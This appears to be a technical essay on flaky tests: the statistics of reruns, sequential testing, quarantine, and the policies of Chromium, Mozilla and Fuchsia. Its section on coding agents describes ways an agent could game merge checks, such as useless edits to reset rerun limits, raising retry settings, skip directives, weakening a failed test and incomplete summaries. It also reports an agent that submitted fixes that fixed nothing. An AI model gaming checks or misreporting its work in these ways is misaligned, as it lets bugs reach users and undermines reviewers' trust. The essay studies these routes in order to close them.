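The author of a change shouldn't decide whether a test failure is flaky, because the author wants to merge the change and already believes the code is right. The same applies to a coding agent told to get a pull request merged. A reviewer or the owner of the failed test is better placed to decide, though experience alone doesn't prevent mistakes. Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, interviewed 14 practitioners about flaky tests. One of them gave random failures caused by memory problems as an example of flakiness, then explained that they had appeared at a customer's site. She had reproduced the bug only after the customer complained, by running the relevant test many times.

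### Comparing with the unchanged code

A reviewer can get better evidence by running the failed test equally often on the code before the change and the code after it. Suppose the test fails in none of 50 runs before the change and in six of 50 after it. If the change made no difference, the six failures would fall at random among the 100 runs. The chance that all six would fall in the later 50 is

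(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95) ≈ 0.013.

This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test. Its p-value of 0.013 is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the team has good reason to blame the change. Five failures would also meet the threshold (0.028), but four would not (0.059). The failure that prompted the comparison shouldn't count, because the team would not have made the comparison otherwise.

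Fifty runs are too few for rarer bugs. If the test never fails on the old code, the chance of seeing at least five failures on the new code depends on the new failure rate:

| Failure rate after the change | Chance that the comparison reveals it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 98% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | about 0.01% |

The team needs about 670 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% failure rate. Chromium's developers use similar numbers of runs when they search old versions for the change that made a test flaky. One of Chromium's tools reruns the test more than 100 times at each version it tries. For V8, the browser's JavaScript engine, Chromium sets the default at 5,000 repetitions, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in about 1,700 runs.

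The comparison needs more runs if the test was already flaky. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a formula for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, and it applies equally to tests. If the failure rate is p₁ before the change and p₂ after it, the number of runs of each version for a 90% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% level is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₂ - p₁)².

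Detecting an increase in the failure rate from 5% to 10% takes about 470 runs of each version. Bhardwaj also recommends a verdict of "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to detect the smallest difference that matters. This is better than clearing the change, because when a comparison has only a 10% chance of finding a bug, not finding it is almost no evidence that the bug is absent.

A new test has no results from before the change. The team can sometimes run it on the old product code, but not if it tests a feature that the change adds. Comparing failure rates on the old and new code also can't detect a bug that was there before the change, such as the suspected race in MicroPython, because the test fails equally often on both versions.

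Before merging a change, Chromium compares a few test runs with and without it. According to Chromium's *CQ*, the system first runs the tests with the change and reruns any group of tests that contains a failure. If a test fails again, the system runs it without the change. It rejects the change only if the test failed both times with the change and passed without it.

Comparing runs with and without the change protects developers from tests that someone else has already broken. But if a new bug makes a stable test fail half the time, both runs with the change fail 25% of the time, so the bug gets in 75% of the time. The rule can also let in a bug that makes a test fail every time. If the test already failed one time in ten before the change, the single run without the change has a 10% chance of failing, and the service then ignores the failure.

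Both versions should run under the same conditions, ideally alternating on the same machines. Chromium reruns the failed group of tests in exactly the same configuration because a failing test often behaves differently when it runs alone.

### Repeated passes for new and changed tests

A team can require a new test to pass several times before adding it to the test suite. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that applies this rule to generated tests. It used two language models to extend the test files for Meta's Android apps, and kept a generated test only if the test compiled, passed all five runs and covered code that the existing tests missed. In an evaluation on two parts of Instagram, 75% of the generated tests compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage.

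Five runs take little time for small tests like these, and they remove the flakiest ones. But the rule also discards tests that have found a bug. TestGen-LLM drops any test that fails on its first run, because the failure doesn't show whether the product is wrong or the test expects the wrong result. If a test passes at first and fails later, the tool drops it as flaky. A generated test that exposes a race condition half the time will almost certainly be dropped, along with its evidence of the race. An agent that filters its own tests this way should report the ones that failed on some runs.

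According to Mozilla's *Test Verification*, a typical new or changed Firefox browser test runs ten times in one browser, then five more times, each in a fresh browser. The sequence then repeats in "chaos mode", a setting meant to provoke intermittent failures. One failure in these 30 runs fails the check. Unless chaos mode makes failures more common, a test that fails one time in ten has a 4% chance of passing the check, and a test that fails one time in 100 has a 74% chance.

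However, a failed check doesn't oblige anyone to withdraw the change. If the check times out after about an hour, it shows up as a success with a note that some tests weren't verified. Developers can also mark a test for the check to skip. Hengst reports in *run test-verify ("TV") tests as part of Phabricator but not on autoland* that the check led to 381 new bug reports in one year. Developers closed 40 of them as fixed, and only 24 of those had someone assigned to them. Hengst proposed running the check while a change is still under review, when its author can more easily repair the test.

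WebKit, Safari's browser engine, had a separate check that ran changed layout tests 100 times. In *Run layout tests in stress mode for 10 iterations*, Jain (2021) proposed ten runs on the regular machines because 100 sometimes took too long. One practitioner whom Habchi and colleagues interviewed wanted 1,000 passes in 1,000 runs across different devices and settings.

Google's Fuchsia operating system project bases the number of reruns on the time available. *Testing for flakiness in CQ* explains that Fuchsia's commit queue (CQ) repeats a test until it has used about as much time as other groups of tests take, up to 2,000 runs. A single failure fails the build. At 2,000 runs, a test that fails 0.15% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once. The commit queue does this automatically when a change affects only a few tests, which can include old tests that cover the changed code.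 It can therefore catch a new race condition in old code paths, which rerunning only new tests would miss.

How much that matters depends on when tests become flaky, and the evidence conflicts. Habchi and colleagues cite a study of 55 Java projects in which 75% of 245 flaky tests were flaky when developers added them. Li (2025), in *How To Manage Flaky Tests in your CI Workflows*, draws on experience at the software companies Dropbox and Databricks, where most flaky tests had been stable for days, weeks or months. Some of those may have been flaky all along, because a test that fails once in 1,000 runs and runs 20 times a day takes 50 days on average to fail for the first time.

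Li argues that a team can't keep flaky tests out by running tests repeatedly. A change can make any existing test flaky, so to catch tests that have started failing 1% of the time, the team would have to run every test about 300 times. A suite that takes five minutes and costs $1 would then take 25 hours and cost $300. This is a good argument against repeating every test, but a much weaker one against repeating only the few tests closest to the change, as Fuchsia does.

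### Setting the number of runs in advance

A team has to choose the number of runs before it sees the results. Suppose it runs a check 24 times and accepts a change with at most three failures. A change that fails 30% of the time then has a 4% chance of acceptance. If a developer who dislikes the result can order another 24 runs and use those instead, the chance rises to 8%. Mozilla's check has a fixed number of runs for each step. Mozilla's developer explained that this was deliberate, to give everyone one standard way to check whether a test is likely to fail often.

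Rerunning a test a fixed number of times wastes runs when the answer is obvious early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this by fixing the rule for when to stop instead of the number of runs. The team chooses a failure rate it will tolerate and one it wants to catch, then keeps a running score of which rate better fits the results. Bhardwaj uses this test to reduce the cost of testing AI agents.

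Suppose the team tolerates a failure rate of 5%, the background rate in the example, and wants to catch 30%. Each failure adds ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, to the score, and each pass subtracts ln(0.95/0.70), or 0.31. To keep the chance of each kind of mistake to about 5%, the team rejects the change when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and accepts it at -2.94. In practice this gives a simple table:

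| Failures so far | Accept after this many passes | Reject if the latest failure came after at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | |
| 1 | 16 | never at one failure |
| 2 | 22 | 2 passes |
| 3 | 28 | 7 passes |
| 4 | 34 | 13 passes |

If the results are fail, pass, pass, fail, the team rejects the change after four runs. Under rerun-until-pass, it would have accepted the change after two. Under the team's rule, a change that fails 5% of runs has a 97% chance of being accepted, after an average of 14 runs. One that fails 30% of runs has a less than 5% chance, after an average of 10. The 24-run rule has similar error rates but always needs all 24 runs.

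If the team used this sequential test for all 1,000 changes in the example, the test would block about 17 correct changes and admit about one intermittent bug per 16,000 changes. Requiring ten passes in ten runs keeps out about as many bugs but blocks 241 correct changes. However, the sequential test needs about 9,700 runs, compared with 5,300 for the ten-pass rule.

Like the earlier formulas, the method assumes that runs are independent, so the team should spread them over different machines and times. The team also needs a limit on the number of runs, after which the change counts as undecided and a person takes over.

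### Quarantine with an owner and an end date

Quarantine removes a flaky test from the set that can block a merge. In Li's example, 1% of 10,000 tests are flaky, and each flaky test fails 1% of the time, so a correct change passes the whole suite only 37% of the time. Quarantining the 100 flaky tests prevents all these false alarms without using machine time on reruns.

But quarantine can also let through bugs that make a test fail every time, which reruns would still catch. In Li's example, rerunning each failed test once already raises the share of correct changes that pass from 37% to 99%, so quarantine adds little.

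Li argues that quarantine loses nothing in practice, because developers who see constant false alarms will ignore the flaky tests anyway. That is plausible where people decide which failures to ignore, but less so with automatic reruns, under which Chromium's flaky tests still caught many regressions. One of Habchi and colleagues' interviewees objected that quarantine hides the problem from the developer, and the user may then run into the bug. Another thought it dangerous because the number of active tests can fall unnoticed.

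Quarantine makes more sense when a test fails so often that reruns can't clear it, or when it takes hours to run. Li also points out that a flaky test that blocks everyone protects its owners while other teams lose time. Quarantine removes that protection, which gives the owners a reason to repair the test if it matters to them.

That works only if the test has an owner who knows about the quarantine. Fuchsia's *test flake policy* tells developers to file a bug with a link to the failure and then, most importantly, to remove the test from the set that blocks merges. The test keeps running on separate machines, so its owner can still see if it starts failing every time. Judging by Mozilla's 381 reports, a bug report may achieve little by itself.

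An end date on a quarantine limits how long the code goes without the test's protection. When the quarantine runs out, for example after 30 days, the owner has to repair the test, delete it openly or request an extension with a reason. A team can also recheck its list of flaky tests automatically. Chromium's *verify flakes* script (2019) tries to reproduce every known flaky failure on a list and raises an alert if one no longer appears. The team can then consider returning the test to normal use, although a rare failure may not have occurred during the recheck.

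### A reason for every rerun

OpenStack requires a stated reason for every rerun. A rule like this keeps a bug out only if having to explain the failure leads someone to read the log and find the cause, because the rule doesn't change the odds that code with a race condition will pass the next run.

The reason therefore has to be something another person can check. "Network problem" could describe almost any failure, while "The package server returned error 503 at 14:10, as it did on three other changes" is easy to confirm or refute. This matters even more for agents, which can write a convincing explanation in seconds. In *That Test isn't Flaky. It's Broken*, Keleher describes setting up a coding agent to repair intermittently failing tests at a former company. When the agent couldn't reproduce a failure, it often settled on a theory and submitted a repair that fixed nothing. It did best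 with failures related to time or test order, where it could reproduce the problem and check whether the repair worked.

### What a coding agent may do

An agent that can rerun checks, change the retry settings and mark tests as flaky can turn almost any intermittent failure into a pass. A team can grant these permissions separately and withhold some of them. No published experiment compares such restrictions, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic of reruns and on how existing projects handle exceptions.

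An agent can reasonably start reruns itself, since a person who approves dozens of them a day will soon stop reading the logs. The limit on reruns should apply to the whole pull request. If the count restarts with every new version, as in Tessl's instructions, an agent can get more attempts by making useless edits. The CI service should count and record the reruns, because an agent's summary may leave something out. Any change that passed only on a rerun should not merge automatically.

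Retry settings need more protection because one edit affects everyone's changes and stays in force after the pull request merges. If an agent raises the limit from three attempts to six, intermittent bugs in every later change are more likely to be merged. These settings are often in ordinary files next to the code, where an agent can edit them. The team can require a named person to approve any change to those files, and can make the CI service use the settings from the main branch rather than the pull request.

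Authors can also weaken the stricter checks in Chromium and Fuchsia. In Chromium, adding the line `Validate-Test-Flakiness: skip` to a change's description turns off the flakiness check for new tests. Another line skips the pre-merge tests and is meant only for undoing a change that broke something. In Fuchsia, an author can lower the number of repetitions in the same way, and if such a request misspells a test's name, the extra runs it asked for are skipped without warning. These exceptions suit projects whose members trust one another. An agent that writes its own change descriptions could use all of them, so the service should ignore such lines from an agent's account.

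A test's owner should decide whether to mark it as flaky, because this is a judgement about the product as well as the test, and the agent whose change has just failed benefits most from the label. The agent can collect evidence, such as 50 runs on the old code and 50 on the new, and propose a quarantine. Chromium has a similar arrangement for tests that it imports automatically from a collection shared by several browsers. According to Chromium's *Enable flaky endorser on Wpt importer*, if a flaky test blocks an import, the person on duty may skip the check and files a bug for the test's owners.

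An agent can also get around all these restrictions by weakening the failed test. A team should require someone other than the agent to approve any edit to a test that has just failed, as it would for a request to quarantine the test.

### Should a team tolerate flaky tests at all?

Keleher thinks the word "flaky" is harmful because it suggests rerunning the test. In this view, a test that fails even once in a million runs is broken and someone should fix it at once. Keleher saw two teams throw away entire test suites and start again after years of reruns had made the results useless. In a suite that normally never fails, each new intermittent failure stands out while the change that caused it is still recent, but when failures are normal, nobody notices the rate rise from one run in 200 to one in 50.

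To find flaky failures early, Keleher runs the whole suite every hour on a version that has already passed. Any failure then points to a problem in the test, the product or the environment. The failures become more common and easier to study when the tests run in reverse order, on busy machines or with random database delays.

Practitioners' accounts give some support to Keleher's worry about habits. In *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022), 335 professional developers and testers were less concerned about the computing resources used by reruns than about losing trust in test results. Several of Habchi and colleagues' interviewees said that people add flaky tests more readily to a suite that is already unreliable. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they come from people who work with such suites every day.

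In 2018, Mark Harman, later one of the TestGen-LLM researchers, and Peter O'Hearn proposed that developers should assume all tests are flaky and treat each result as evidence about a probability. Large systems depend on networks, clocks and other services that no team fully controls, so it is hard to guarantee that every test will always give the same result. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, just as a single failure is, yet rerun-until-pass accepts code after one pass. The comparisons and sequential tests described above put this idea into practice.

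A team that reads test results as probabilities can still use the wrong probability. An engineer told Habchi and colleagues that an internal system gave each test a flakiness score, and that a score of 90% meant she could carry on with her day. But that score describes the test's history. Like the first Chromium predictor's verdicts, it doesn't show whether today's failure is a false alarm.

The two sides also assume very different test suites. Keleher's example has 10,000 tests, 5% of which each fail once in 100,000 runs, so the whole suite fails falsely in about one run in 200. At that rate, the team in the example would block only 3 of its 600 correct changes with a single attempt, and 29 if it required ten passes. In Li's example, the suite fails falsely in 63% of runs, and a single attempt would block 380 correct changes. According to Chromium, which has roughly 20,000 flaky tests, almost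 no change would get in without retries.

Chromium's developers have argued about retries. In *Flakes & retries*, Wez (2017) relayed two proposals to the project's mailing list, to run tests ten times as often and to remove retries from most tests so that flaky ones couldn't get in. The project still retries failed tests. According to its guide, retries only modestly increase the chance that a new flaky test gets in, while they greatly reduce the harm it does to later changes. This makes sense when the test is faulty, but when the product is at fault, fewer blocked changes also mean fewer warnings about a bug that has already reached users.

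In practice, Keleher's and Li's positions are closer than they sound. Keleher accepts that a very large company may have to retry and track failures, and recommends disabling a broken test if nobody suitable can fix it immediately, which is a form of quarantine. Li wants developers to make their tests and products as predictable as they can. A small team with few flaky tests can follow Keleher, and can then set much stricter acceptance rules. A large team with thousands of flaky tests needs reruns to merge anything, but it can still keep a record of failures, separate passes on rerun from ordinary passes, and use its extra runs on the tests nearest to each change.

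### The policies side by side

The figures below use the example of 1,000 changes with a 5% background flake rate, in which 600 changes are correct and 100 have a bug that makes the check fail half the time. They assume that attempts are independent.

| Policy | Intermittent bugs admitted, of 100 | Correct changes blocked, of 600 | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48 | 30 | 1,000 checks |
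| Any pass in three | 86 | 0.1 | 1,700 checks |
| Any pass in three, with a reason for each rerun | 86, or fewer if people find bugs while looking for a reason | 0.1 or slightly more | Up to 1,700 checks |
| Three verdicts, with a reviewer who is right four times in five | 55 | 6 | 1,700 checks, plus 68 reviews |
| One attempt, then 50 runs before and 50 after the change for each failure | 48 | Up to 1.5 | 1,000 checks, plus 100 runs of the failed test for each of 383 failures |
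| 30 passes for new and changed tests, one attempt for the rest | Almost none that a new or changed test can reveal, otherwise 48 | 30, plus those with flaky new tests | 1,000 checks, plus 29 runs of each new or changed test |
| Sequential test on every change | 0.1 | 17 | 9,700 checks |
| Ten passes in ten | 0.1 | 241 | 5,300 checks |
| Quarantine of flaky tests, one attempt for the rest | All that only a quarantined test can reveal, otherwise about half | Fewer than 30, depending on how many false alarms came from the quarantined tests | 1,000 checks |
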